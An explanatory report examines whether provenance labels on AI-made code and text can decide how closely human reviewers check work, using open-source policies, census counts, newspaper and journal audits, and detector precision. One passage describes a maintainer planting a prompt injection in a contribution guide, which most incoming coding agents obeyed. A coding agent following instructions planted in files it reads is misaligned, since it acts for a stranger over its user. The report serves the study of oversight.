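# Whether provenance labels on AI-generated code and text are reliable enough to route oversight

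## What is a provenance label, and how is it used to decide who reviews what?

A provenance label is a mark on a piece of work that identifies who or what made it. On a code change, it may be a line naming the AI tool that wrote the code. On an article, it may be an author's note or the result from a program that looks for machine-written prose. Software projects have recorded who wrote what for decades, but some projects and companies now want to use the label to decide how closely someone checks the work. This decision is called routing, and it means choosing whether an artifact (a finished piece of work that a person can review, such as a code change, a report or an article) gets close review, light review or none.

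Projects are under pressure to route reviews because coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run tests and submit changes with little human input, produce changes quickly and cheaply, while review still takes a person who understands the code. Cabunoc Mayes reports on GitHub's own blog that developers on GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, merged nearly 45 million pull requests (proposals to change a code base) a month in 2025, up 23% on the year before. That count mixes people's work with agents' work, but maintainers, the often unpaid people who run open-source projects, describe the same pressure. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, quote the maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a popular add-on for the command line: "review is the bottleneck. Not code generation." They also recount that a contributor used the coding agent Claude Code to generate a 19,000-line pull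 request to Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, and that more than 80 developers responded by petitioning for a ban on AI-assisted contributions.

Besides time, reviewers have lost some of their ability to judge the thought behind a change from how tidy it is. Clean code and a fast turnaround used to suggest that somebody had taken the trouble to understand the project, but Cabunoc Mayes points out that AI now supplies both in seconds. A label looks like an easy replacement for that signal.

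### From prompt to merge

In a hypothetical case, a developer tells an agent that invoices show the wrong date for customers in Japan and asks for a fix. The agent reads the relevant files, finds a function that ignores time zones, rewrites it, adds a test and runs the test suite. It saves the result as a commit, which is a recorded change to the code base with a message describing it. The developer or the agent then opens a pull request containing that commit. After automated checks run, a maintainer reads the change and either rejects it, asks for corrections, or approves it and merges it into the project.

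A label can attach at nearly every step, and the useful way to sort labels is by who vouches for them.

| Label | Who vouches | Where it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The submitter | Usually the pull request description |
| Commit trailer | The coding tool | The last lines of the commit message |
| Platform account | The hosting platform | The author's name on the pull request |
| Detector's verdict | Software that judges the content alone | Any time after submission |
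| Attestation | The holder of a signing key | A signed record made alongside the work |

A disclosure takes the submitter one sentence to write, and its accuracy depends on their honesty and on what they count as AI use. Projects often leave the threshold vague, with words such as "significant" or "meaningful". The maintainers of Godot, a game engine, are unusually specific. In defining "substantial" code, they presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial.

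A commit trailer is a structured line in a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by", which some coding agents add by default. Because it is plain text, anyone can add or delete one before submitting, so it is reliable only if nobody has edited the message. A platform account is harder to alter because GitHub records which account opened a pull request. But an agent running on a developer's own machine will normally submit under the developer's name, so the account doesn't show that the tool was used.

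Detectors need no one's cooperation, but their results are only guesses. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's operator puts into its output, makes the guess easier. People also try to spot AI output by eye. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, tag pull requests that seem to have no human behind them as "maybe automated", and the project closes these after three days unless a real person responds. Attestations, cryptographically signed records of how an artifact was made, are the only kind of label designed for outsiders to check, and few projects have them yet.

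### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The best-known example of routing by label is a reported Amazon rule that more senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, though the rule may never have been in force. In early March 2026, some customers of Amazon's shop could not check out, see prices or open their account pages. The outage tracker Downdetector logged more than 22,000 reports, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays the Financial Times's subsequent report on internal emails and briefs. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently" and that the weekly operations meeting would discuss it. A briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning wide damage from each, and listed "Gen-AI assisted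 changes" among the factors. Treadwell's email reportedly announced the sign-off rule as one of several new guardrails.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the requirement as fact and said it was new, since Amazon had always reviewed code but had never had a separate approval step for AI output. Amazon denied this. It told Fortune, which published Rogelberg's article, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, and that the meeting was a regular one. It added that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* adds two details that complicate the denial somewhat. CNBC reported that somebody had removed the bullet point on generative AI from the memo before the meeting. A month earlier, the Financial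 Times had blamed Amazon's coding agent Kiro for outages at its cloud business, including one that lasted 13 hours. Amazon disputed that account in a blog post that blamed people instead.

No public evidence settles who is right. The reporters had documents, and Amazon builds AI coding tools, so it has an interest in playing down the tools' role in outages. Treadwell may also have announced a measure that the company then dropped or never made formal. The safest conclusion is that a senior executive reportedly wanted such a rule, which is much weaker than evidence that a company of Amazon's size uses one.

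The reported rule is still a useful example because it sorts changes by the engineer's seniority, which any employer has on file, and by whether AI assisted, which somebody has to declare or detect. If Amazon's account of the incidents is accurate, a label on AI-written code would have flagged none of them, including the one that involved AI.

### What open-source projects have written down

Open-source projects publish their rules, so the evidence there is much better. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for policies on AI contributions, added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, and classified all 281 by hand. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure is required by 48.8% and explicitly optional in 4.6%, and the rest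 don't mention it. More of the policies, 67.3%, require a high level of human involvement, such as the contributor having reviewed and tested the change and being able to explain it.

Those percentages cover only projects that wrote a policy. The search found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories, so the 137 policies that require disclosure amount to roughly 7% of the projects examined. The practice is also very new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted solely to AI policy over time, and 84 of them date from 2026.

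Projects that want a label disagree about where to put it. Their policies most often name the pull request description (64.7%), followed by the commit message (26.7%). The maintainers of RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, require an "Assisted-by" trailer and rule out "Co-authored-by". Those of requests, a Python library for web traffic, tell contributors to remove AI co-author tags and take ownership of every line. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the instruction files that 6,006 popular repositories keep for agents. Among the repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit naming the AI, about twice as many as require it. For pull requests, however, 5.8% require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the rules. In a project that bans AI trailers, the absence of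 one doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the commit.

A disclosure rule becomes a routing rule only when somebody treats the labelled work differently, and here three projects make instructive contrasts.

The maintainers of Spec Kit, a development toolkit from GitHub, come closest to using labels directly to decide how much review a contribution gets. Yang and colleagues found that the maintainers require contributors to disclose any kind of AI assistance because, they say, it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply" without disclosure. Contributors must also state the extent of the help, for example whether AI wrote documentation comments or generated code.

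At picoclaw, a project whose maintainers say they built it largely with AI, contributors must choose one of three levels. "Fully AI-generated" means AI wrote the code and the contributor reviewed and validated it. "Mostly AI-generated" means AI produced a draft that the contributor changed significantly. "Mostly human-written" means the contributor led and AI provided suggestions or nothing. Fixed levels make changes easy to sort, but the bottom level combines purely human work with lightly assisted work, so the scale can't be used to identify every change that involved AI. Kornia, a computer vision library, has a separate level for work without any AI. Its maintainers concede that the line between "assisted" and "generated" is fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone over it. The Apache Software Foundation makes a similar distinction with two trailers, "Assisted-by" and "Generated-by", so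 that later reviewers can find the changes that AI led.

Labels bring extra scrutiny elsewhere, but the contribution guide for Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing cloud infrastructure, offers faster handling. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes the guide, which asks AI agents to identify themselves in the pull request title "for expedited processing". The offer may be worth little, since expedited processing could also mean a fast rejection. In *AI Usage*, HashiCorp asks for disclosure in the description, requires that a human own the submitting account, and refuses submissions from bot accounts used for code generation. An agent working under a person's account could satisfy both documents.

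A maintainer's experiment, described in Glama's *open source has a bot problem* (2026), gives that suspicion some support. Swamped by automated submissions, the maintainer added a prompt injection (text meant to steer an AI system that reads it) to the contribution guide. It offered a fast track to any agent that ended its pull request title with three robot emojis. Within 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis. The maintainer judged that another 8 came from bots that had not followed the instruction.

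Some projects do not route by label. Of the 67 that Yang and colleagues studied, 13, including the data-transfer tool curl, apply their ordinary quality standards whether or not AI was involved. The sample favours prominent projects with explicit policies, so it cannot show how common this is. Projects can also route by other features of a change, such as its size. The team behind AutoGPT, an agent project, has an automated test in which eight agents examine a pull request. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports that the team runs this test only on very small or very large pull requests because of the cost.

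### How to score a label

Whether a label is reliable enough for routing depends on a few quantities. The emoji experiment provides numbers for them if we accept the maintainer's judgement of which submissions came from bots.

The base rate is the share of all artifacts that AI made, here 29 of 40, or about 73%. Recall is the share of AI-made artifacts that are flagged, here 21 of 29, or 72%. Precision is the share of flagged artifacts that AI made, which is 100% if no human added the emojis. The false positive rate is the share of human-made artifacts that are flagged, here 0 of 11.

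Which of these matters most depends on what the label triggers. If it triggers closer review, poor recall means that some AI-made changes get only light review, and poor precision means that reviewers spend time on human work that didn't need closer review. If the label leads to faster review, as promised in Terraform's guide, people can use a false label to get their changes reviewed sooner.

Precision can mislead because it changes with the base rate even when the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and runs over 10,000 changes. If AI made half of them, it flags 4,000 correctly and 250 wrongly, for a precision of 94%. If AI made only 500, it flags 400 correctly and 475 wrongly, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Researchers often summarise detectors with ROC AUC instead, which is the chance that a detector scores a random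 AI-made item above a random human-made one, where 0.5 is guessing. ROC AUC doesn't take the base rate into account, so a detector with a good ROC AUC can still have low precision.

Base rates vary widely in practice. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that nearly 30% of all GitHub projects had adopted coding agents in early 2026, compared with 76% of new ones. A gap that large suggests that the same detector at the same setting could be reliable in a new project and misleading in an old one, although adoption figures don't measure what share of a project's changes agents write.

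## How often is AI-made code and text labelled, and how often is the label wrong?

Whether AI-written code has a label that a routing rule can use depends heavily on which tool the developer used and how they set it up. Coding agents often save their finished work in Git, the program that records changes, and usually write the commit message too. Some agents add a "Co-authored-by" trailer with their own name and leave the developer as the main author. A few list themselves as the author, and others add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogued these conventions for more than 30 tools and found little uniformity.

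A trailer can be missing for ordinary reasons. Some agents can't make commits, so the developer commits the work by hand, without a trailer. Anthropic's Claude Code signs its commits by default, but one setting turns the signature off, and some projects forbid it in their instruction files. Older assistants that complete a line or a block inside the editor don't touch the commit message, so they leave no trace. Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40% of the projects with some sign of a coding agent have none in their commits. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it.

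Defaults probably also explain much of the difference between tools. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, classified 14,300 commits from established GitHub projects by how clearly each message credited an AI tool. Of the commits associated with Claude, 80.5% gave explicit credit, compared with 9.0% for GitHub's Copilot, which began as an editor assistant. Explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025. That rise may be due as much to agents that sign commits automatically as to developers becoming more open about using AI.

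However, Kraishan found these commits by searching messages for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "ai generated". The sample excludes commits whose messages never mention AI, so even the 80.5% doesn't measure how often Claude's work is labelled.

### Counting labels across 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, tried to count traces of agents across open source. They used December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots of World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million repositories. They searched for commits from agents' accounts, telltale text in commit messages, developers' names with a tool's name attached, and configuration files that agents read.

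The number of labelled Claude Code commits found depends heavily on which labels are searched. In the October 2025 snapshot, searching for the tool's own account found 28,154 commits. Adding signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, so the account search had found only 3.3% of them. A project that routed changes by author name alone would have missed nearly all of these labelled commits.

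The total of 850,157 could be too high or too low. Khosravani and Mockus checked a sample of message matches by hand and found that only 75% of those from that snapshot were correct. The sample pooled several tools, so the rate for Claude Code alone could be better or worse. If it were also 75%, the true total would be about 640,000 and the account lookup would have found 4.4% of it, still a more than twentyfold undercount.

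However, the census may have missed many labelled commits. In the same month, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub directly and got about 2.7 million matches for the address that Claude Code puts in its trailer. They warn that GitHub's counts are imprecise and can include false matches, and the census removes duplicate copies of projects, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a threefold gap suggests the census is incomplete even for commits with a visible signature.

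Small changes to the search can also change the count greatly. For Replit, a service that builds apps from prompts, the first search pattern matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. Once Khosravani and Mockus added a second trailer that Replit uses, the count became 312,705. A search for authors called "Claude" matched too many commits, because some of the authors were people with that name. Of eight matches checked in one snapshot, none came from the AI.

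In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects contained configuration files written for Claude, but 36.4% of these projects had no commit with a Claude signature. As with the 40% figure above, outsiders can't tell how many of those projects used Claude without signing the commits and how many didn't use it.

The census also gives some idea of how much of a project's work agents do. Adoption figures don't measure this. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimated that 22% to 29% of GitHub projects had adopted agents in February 2026, which leaves open how much those projects used them. In the April 2026 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus looked only at projects with at least one AI-attributed commit. In those projects, AI-attributed commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% by March 2026, excluding conventional bots. The true share of AI-made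 commits must be higher, but by an unknown amount.

### Commits and pull requests show different agents

Researchers can also look for agents in pull requests, which carry marks that commits lack. For example, OpenAI's Codex normally gives its branches (separate working copies of the code) names that begin with "codex/", though users can change this. The AIDev dataset lists 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories, from December 2024 to July 2025, and includes human pull requests for comparison. Khosravani and Mockus compare it with their own count of commits up to the October 2025 snapshot.

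| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Counting only pull requests makes Codex look dominant and Claude Code negligible, and counting only commits reverses the picture, mostly because the two agents' work reaches projects differently. Codex runs in the cloud and submits pull requests. When maintainers merge these, they often "squash" all the commits into one with a new message, which removes the agent's name. Claude Code usually works on the developer's machine and signs commits directly.

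The difference in dates explains some of the gap in the table, but not most of it. During the period AIDev covers, the commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, 79% of which were missing from AIDev. The commit search, in turn, found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev lists Codex. The gap may be narrower today. According to Robbes and colleagues, Claude Code's normal workflow did not include pull requests until the end of September 2025, after AIDev's period had ended.

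AIDev's "human" pull requests, which researchers use as the baseline for judging whether agents' work is better or worse than people's, may therefore include some agent work. Claude Code was active in about 5,600 repositories where AIDev has no record of it. A developer in one of them could have opened a pull request full of Claude's work under their own name, with nothing in it to identify the agent. A dataset that looks for marks on pull requests would count that work as human. Such mislabelling makes agents' and people's pull requests look more alike than they are, and it probably affects the heaviest users of unmarked tools most.

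What agents seem to be doing also depends on whether researchers look at pull requests or commits. Cognition's agent Devin leaves marks in both, so the two can be compared for a single tool. Among those whose titles or messages state a type, new features make up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of its commits, while bug fixes make up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. The two samples come from different sets of projects, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a team that based its review rules on evidence from labelled pull requests could easily misjudge the agent work that arrives as ordinary commits.

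### When projects ask for disclosure

Trailers, the attribution lines in commit messages, mostly reflect software defaults, while disclosures in the text of pull requests depend on people choosing to write them. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) searched for both in 11 quantum computing projects and 8 mainstream scientific Python projects from January to September 2026. Many projects have a pull request template that asks about AI use, so the researchers first removed the template's wording to avoid counting its question as a disclosure.

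In the median quantum project, 0.57% of commits and 0.43% of pull requests disclosed AI use, compared with 1.54% and 4.56% in the median mainstream project. All eight mainstream projects have templates that ask contributors to declare AI use, but only three of the quantum projects do. The templates may increase disclosure, but the two groups differ in other ways, and disclosure was still uncommon in the median mainstream project.

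Those rates look very low compared with how many people in the field say they use AI. Li and colleagues also surveyed the quantum software community, and 715 of the 917 people who answered the question on AI use (78%) said they use it for quantum work. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey included tasks such as reading papers, and people who sometimes use AI won't use it for every change. Even so, if 78% of people use AI, it would be very unusual for less than 1% of pull requests to be made with its help.

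A few people can also account for most of a project's labels. In one project, half of the commits made in 2026 carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the 1,145 disclosing commits. The labelling rate in such a project is high because one person is diligent or uses a tool that adds the disclosure automatically, so it is a poor guide to whether another contributor will disclose AI use.

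Developers' own accounts suggest that inconsistent labelling is normal. *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (Kashif, Liang and Tahir, 2025) surveyed 111 developers and found that 13.5% always declare AI-generated code, 63.1% sometimes do and 23.4% never do. The survey concerned comments inside the code, so someone in the "never" group might still leave a commit trailer. Developers who sometimes declare matter more for routing than those who never do. A maintainer could learn to ignore a missing label from someone who never adds one, but a missing label from someone who labels only some of their AI-made work is always ambiguous.

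Apart from errors caused by false matches, all these rates are lower bounds on how much AI contributes to code, because researchers can count AI-made changes only when a person or tool has marked them, and they count all others as human. None of the studies of code has an independent list of which changes AI made. Researchers can therefore tell that labels are rare among all changes, but not what share of AI-made changes have a label. That share is the recall, which a routing rule depends on.

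### Newspapers, journals and conference papers

Articles and papers have no equivalent of a commit trailer, so researchers who want to know how much AI-made text goes unlabelled usually find it with a detector. The detector supplies the denominator (the number of AI-made items that should have had a label), so its errors carry over into the result.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles through Pangram, a commercial detector. The articles came from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use. A recall of 3.5% would make disclosure useless for finding AI-made articles. The version published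 under the same title at a computational linguistics conference (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2026) reports five disclosures in 100 flagged articles, which leads to the same conclusion.

Pangram's makers are among the authors, so they have an interest in the detector looking good. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. The detector flagged five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flags in the main sample would be wrong. Missed articles are a bigger uncertainty, because the 3.5% covers only text that Pangram could recognise.

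Disclosure was rare, but most of these newspapers had no public rule requiring it. Of the 200 newspapers in the manual check, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under stated conditions, and two banned it. Academic journals are a better test of whether a rule produces labels, because most of them have such a rule.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals (about 70%) required authors to disclose AI use. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found disclosures in 76 (about 0.1%). The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025.

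The 0.1% is a share of all papers, including those whose authors used no AI. To estimate AI use, He and Bu applied a statistical method that estimates the AI content of a large group of papers but can't identify which individual papers contain it. They calculated that, in early 2025, about 40 papers showed evidence of AI for each one that disclosed it. This ratio is rough because it compares an estimated proportion of AI content with a proportion of papers, and because the method can mistake formulaic or non-native English for AI writing.

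The count of 76 is probably too low as well. The search covered methods sections and acknowledgements, but journals' second most common choice for the statement is a separate section just before the references. Some journals also collect it in a cover letter or submission form, which readers don't see. But even if the search missed nine out of ten statements, only about 1% of the papers would have had one.

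Disclosure was much more common at two large computer science conferences. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted to EMNLP 2025, which covers language technology. They used no detector, so these are again percentages of all papers, but the rates are high enough to be informative anyway. If the statements are true, at least 64% of the AI-assisted ICLR papers disclosed their use of AI, because the number of AI-assisted papers can't exceed the total.

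Several things could explain why the disclosure rate was 0.1% in journals and 64% at ICLR. ICLR encouraged authors to give the statement its own section of the paper, so they knew where to put it and could see that others were writing one. The ICLR papers are also more recent, and machine learning researchers may be more willing to admit using AI. The available figures can't separate these causes, but they show that disclosure can be common, at least in a community where using AI is unremarkable.

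Of the statements at ICLR, 96.5% mention editing the paper's language, 16.1% mention code, and 2.1% mention generating synthetic data, which can affect the results directly. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer science researchers, who rated language editing among the uses that least need disclosure and synthetic data as the use that most needs it. A conference that sent every paper with a statement to closer review would therefore spend most of that effort on papers whose authors had used AI to edit their language.

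Some disclosure statements may not describe the paper at all. The same three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common, and Pangram flagged it as AI-generated. Authors can therefore satisfy a disclosure requirement without saying what they did. The 95 copies are under 1% of the ICLR statements, so they don't show that most disclosure is boilerplate, although Mohapatra and Pruthi found other duplicates too.

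### When VS Code credited Copilot with human work

Missing labels are far more common than false ones in the evidence so far, but in spring 2026 an update to Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used code editor, produced false labels automatically. The It's FOSS article *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* describes what happened.

In March, VS Code 1.110 introduced a setting, off by default, that could add "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits containing AI-generated code. In April, a product manager at Microsoft proposed changing the default to "all", the broadest option, which covers any commit AI contributed to, even if it only completed a single line. A member of the VS Code team merged the change on April 16.

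Users soon noticed Copilot's name on work it had nothing to do with. The Hacker News thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author* attributes this to that version. Because of a separate bug, the co-author trailer appeared even for people who had switched off VS Code's AI features. The editor added it after the user had finished writing the commit message, so they had no chance to see and delete it. One developer threw away a message that Copilot had suggested, wrote a new one by hand and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

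It's FOSS reports that Microsoft made the change without a release note. Users in the Hacker News thread pointed to an entry in the release notes, but one complained that the highlighted links at the top skipped over it. The team member who had merged the change apologised, saying that there was no ill intent and that some customers expect this kind of labelling. The correction, planned for version 1.119, turned the setting off by default again and fixed the bug. TechRadar reported that it remained unclear whether the original behaviour was intended.

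Fixing the editor doesn't correct the commits already made. In *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, a contributor to a repository run by 3GPP, the mobile telephone standards body, asks to replace the message on one affected commit. Git calculates a commit's identifier partly from its message, so correcting the message changes the identifier of that commit and of every later commit built on it. Many projects will reasonably decide that correcting a wrong co-author isn't worth the disruption, and the false credit will stay in their history.

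It's FOSS gives no count of the affected commits, so the false positive rate is unknown. But the episode weakens the assumption that a trailer from a known tool is good evidence that the tool took part, which looks safe in most of the studies above. For commits made with the affected versions of VS Code, Copilot's trailer shows only which editor the developer used. The errors were also concentrated among users of that editor, so a team whose members all used it could have seen most of its human work suddenly labelled "AI-assisted". A rule that sent such work to senior reviewers would have overloaded them.

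### Work that is partly human and partly AI

Even without the bug, the "all" setting would have put the same trailer on a commit that Copilot wrote entirely and on one where it only completed a variable name. Both trailers would be accurate. A yes-or-no label has to set a cutoff for how much AI involvement counts, which is a problem for the large amount of work that people and AI do together.

In the newspaper audit, Pangram classified 42.7% of the flagged articles as "mixed", meaning that some passages looked human and others looked AI-generated. Among the flagged pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, about 86% were mixed. Russell and colleagues stress that they can't infer what the AI did in such an article. The reporter might have written a draft and asked a chatbot to smooth some paragraphs, or rewritten the opening of a chatbot's draft.

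They also found an article in a local California newspaper, the *Calexico Chronicle*, that Pangram classified as human-written although it contained a quotation that looked AI-generated. The quotation probably came from a prepared statement that somebody sent the reporter. The reporter could have declared in good faith that they used no AI, and the article would still have contained AI-generated text.

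The final commit doesn't show most of the process behind the code, such as whether the developer watched the agent closely, rewrote half of its output or accepted everything unread. Khosravani and Mockus tried to separate these cases for 146 commits with a genuine AI signature. They judged that a person had written seven of them with the agent credited as co-author, and that the agent had written or formatted the rest. They still recommend reading a signature only as a sign that an agent "touched" the commit, which doesn't establish authorship.

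Developers apply their own thresholds when deciding whether to declare AI use. The developers Kashif and colleagues surveyed tend to declare AI code they used with little modification, but often see no need to once they have changed it heavily. This convention is sensible, and under it a missing label would carry some information about human involvement. But a rule requiring disclosure of "any AI assistance" would also cover heavily modified code, and a maintainer can't tell which standard a contributor followed. One comment in their collection credits a piece of code as "75% human, 25% AI", but it's unclear how anyone would measure that or how a reviewer should use the figure.

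The researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey seemed to care about human involvement at least as much as about the presence of AI. They rated the need to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with descriptions that left the human role open, ratings rose by about half a point when the description said that the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when it said that the author did most of the work and checked the AI's output closely. Most respondents also wanted disclosures to describe human oversight (62%) and to state that the authors take responsibility (71%). Only 23% of the ICLR disclosures and 2% of the EMNLP disclosures included such a statement.

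A project that wants a yes-or-no label has to choose between two meanings, and each has a drawback. "Yes" can mean that AI had any part in the work. Tools can record this automatically when they work properly, but where most people use AI, the label will eventually cover most submissions. Sending all of those to closer review would be much the same as reviewing everything closely. "Yes" can instead mean that AI produced the work and no person substantially checked or revised it. That would pick out a smaller group that reviewers have more reason to worry about, but usually only the contributor knows whether the label applies, and a contributor who didn't check the work would have to admit it.

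## Can software recognise AI-made code when the label is missing?

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over a pull request to an open-source media player. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits had an agent's signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. But the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the available evidence doesn't show who was right. A detector that could tell from the commits themselves whether an agent wrote the code would help in this case and with the much larger number of unlabelled changes that nobody has questioned.

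Horikawa and colleagues built several detectors for AI-made code and tested them on real commits. The detectors are fairly good at ranking agents' commits above people's, but people wrote most of the commits they flag.

### Building a detector of agent commits

To build a detector, researchers need commits whose authorship they know or assume. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories. They identified Claude Code's commits by its co-author trailer, and those of Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's agent Jules by their accounts. They removed commits by conventional bots and treated the rest as human-written if they had no recognised sign of AI. The main experiments used about 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026, of which 5.9% had an agent's signature.

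OpenAI's Codex is missing from the list because it leaves too few traces. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Codex's commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login, and fewer than 2% have any marker. Any Codex contributions to these repositories are therefore probably in the "human" group.

The researchers then masked the signatures, because a detector trained on intact commits would mostly look for the trailer and be no help when it was missing. They deleted lines with attributions, links to tools and vendors' templates, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. Masking every signature is hard, because some lines identify an agent without naming it, and any that remain can make a detector look much better than it is. Copilot's agent, for example, often leaves a line reading "Initial plan". Among commits of similar size, one detector had a ROC AUC (where 0.5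 is guessing) of 0.907 for Copilot when the researchers left in these lines and the remaining co-author trailers, but only 0.737 when they removed them.

After masking, Horikawa and colleagues turned the commits into numbers in two ways. First, they took 39 measurements of each commit, covering the length and format of its message, the types of files it changed, the size of the change, and the style and vocabulary of the added code. They dropped measurements that largely duplicated others, which left 32. Second, they applied TF-IDF to the commit message and the diff (the lines added and removed). TF-IDF is a standard method that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one document but rare in the rest.

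A learning algorithm then finds which numbers are associated with agents. For the 32 measurements, the main algorithm was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For TF-IDF, it was logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from each word. Both give each commit a score, and the detector flags commits that score above a cutoff. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 on a separate set of commits. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low.

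Finally, they tested the detectors only on repositories not used in training. Otherwise a detector could score well by learning which projects use agents heavily, and that would not help in a new project.

### Two out of three flags are wrong

The TF-IDF detector ranked commits best on the full test, with a ROC AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.792 for XGBoost. At its chosen cutoff, it found about half of the agents' commits (recall 0.497), and about two-thirds of the commits it flagged were human (precision 0.332).

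In 10,000 commits with the same mix of authors, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by agents | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Made by people | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector wrongly flags 590 of 9,410 human commits, a false positive rate of about 6.3%. That sounds tolerable, but there are 16 human commits for every agent commit, so even a low error rate on human work produces more flags than the agents do. Bayes' formula gives the general relationship:

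precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, correctly flagged agent commits make up 0.497 × 0.059, or about 0.029, of all commits. Wrongly flagged human commits make up 0.063 × 0.941, or about 0.059. The detector's precision is therefore 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.059), or about 33%. If agents had made half of the commits and the detector's error rates had stayed the same, its precision would have been 89%.

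A flag multiplies the odds that an agent made a commit by the ratio of the recall to the false positive rate, which is about eight here. This raises the odds from about 1:16 to about 1:2, or one chance in three. For nine out of ten flags to be right at this base rate, the ratio would have to exceed 140. A detector that still found half of the agents' commits would then need a false positive rate of about 0.35%, about one-eighteenth of the rate Horikawa and colleagues measured.

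They also tried a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on a sample of 4,000 commits. Given 16 labelled examples, it had a ROC AUC of 0.802. XGBoost had 0.783 on the same commits, a difference within the margin of error. At the real base rate, GPT-6 Sol's precision would have been 14%. A newer model might do better, but it would have to be much better.

### Why another study looks so much better

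On its own, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) would probably convince a maintainer that detection works. The system it describes recognises coding agents from their pull requests, and it separates AI-authored pull requests from human ones with a "balanced F1" of 0.89. Ghaleb tested it on the AIDev dataset, which takes its labels from agents' accounts and other marks, after removing trailers, links, templates and tool names from the pull requests.

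"Balanced" means that half the pull requests in the test came from agents and half from humans. The false positive rate can't be calculated from the F1 alone, but a detector with 89% recall and an 11% false positive rate would have this F1 in a balanced test. If agents made only 5.9% of the items, as in the commits above, that detector would flag 1,560 of 10,000 items. Of those flags, 525 would be correct, so its precision would be about 0.34.

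This is almost the same as the 0.332 that Horikawa and colleagues found, because a flag from this hypothetical detector also multiplies the odds that an agent made the work by about eight. The two would have nearly the same precision at any base rate: about 89% if agents made half of the work, two-thirds if they made a fifth, and 7% or 8% if they made one item in a hundred. The hypothetical detector has higher recall, finding 89% of agents' work instead of 50%, but it produces nearly twice as many flags for reviewers to check.

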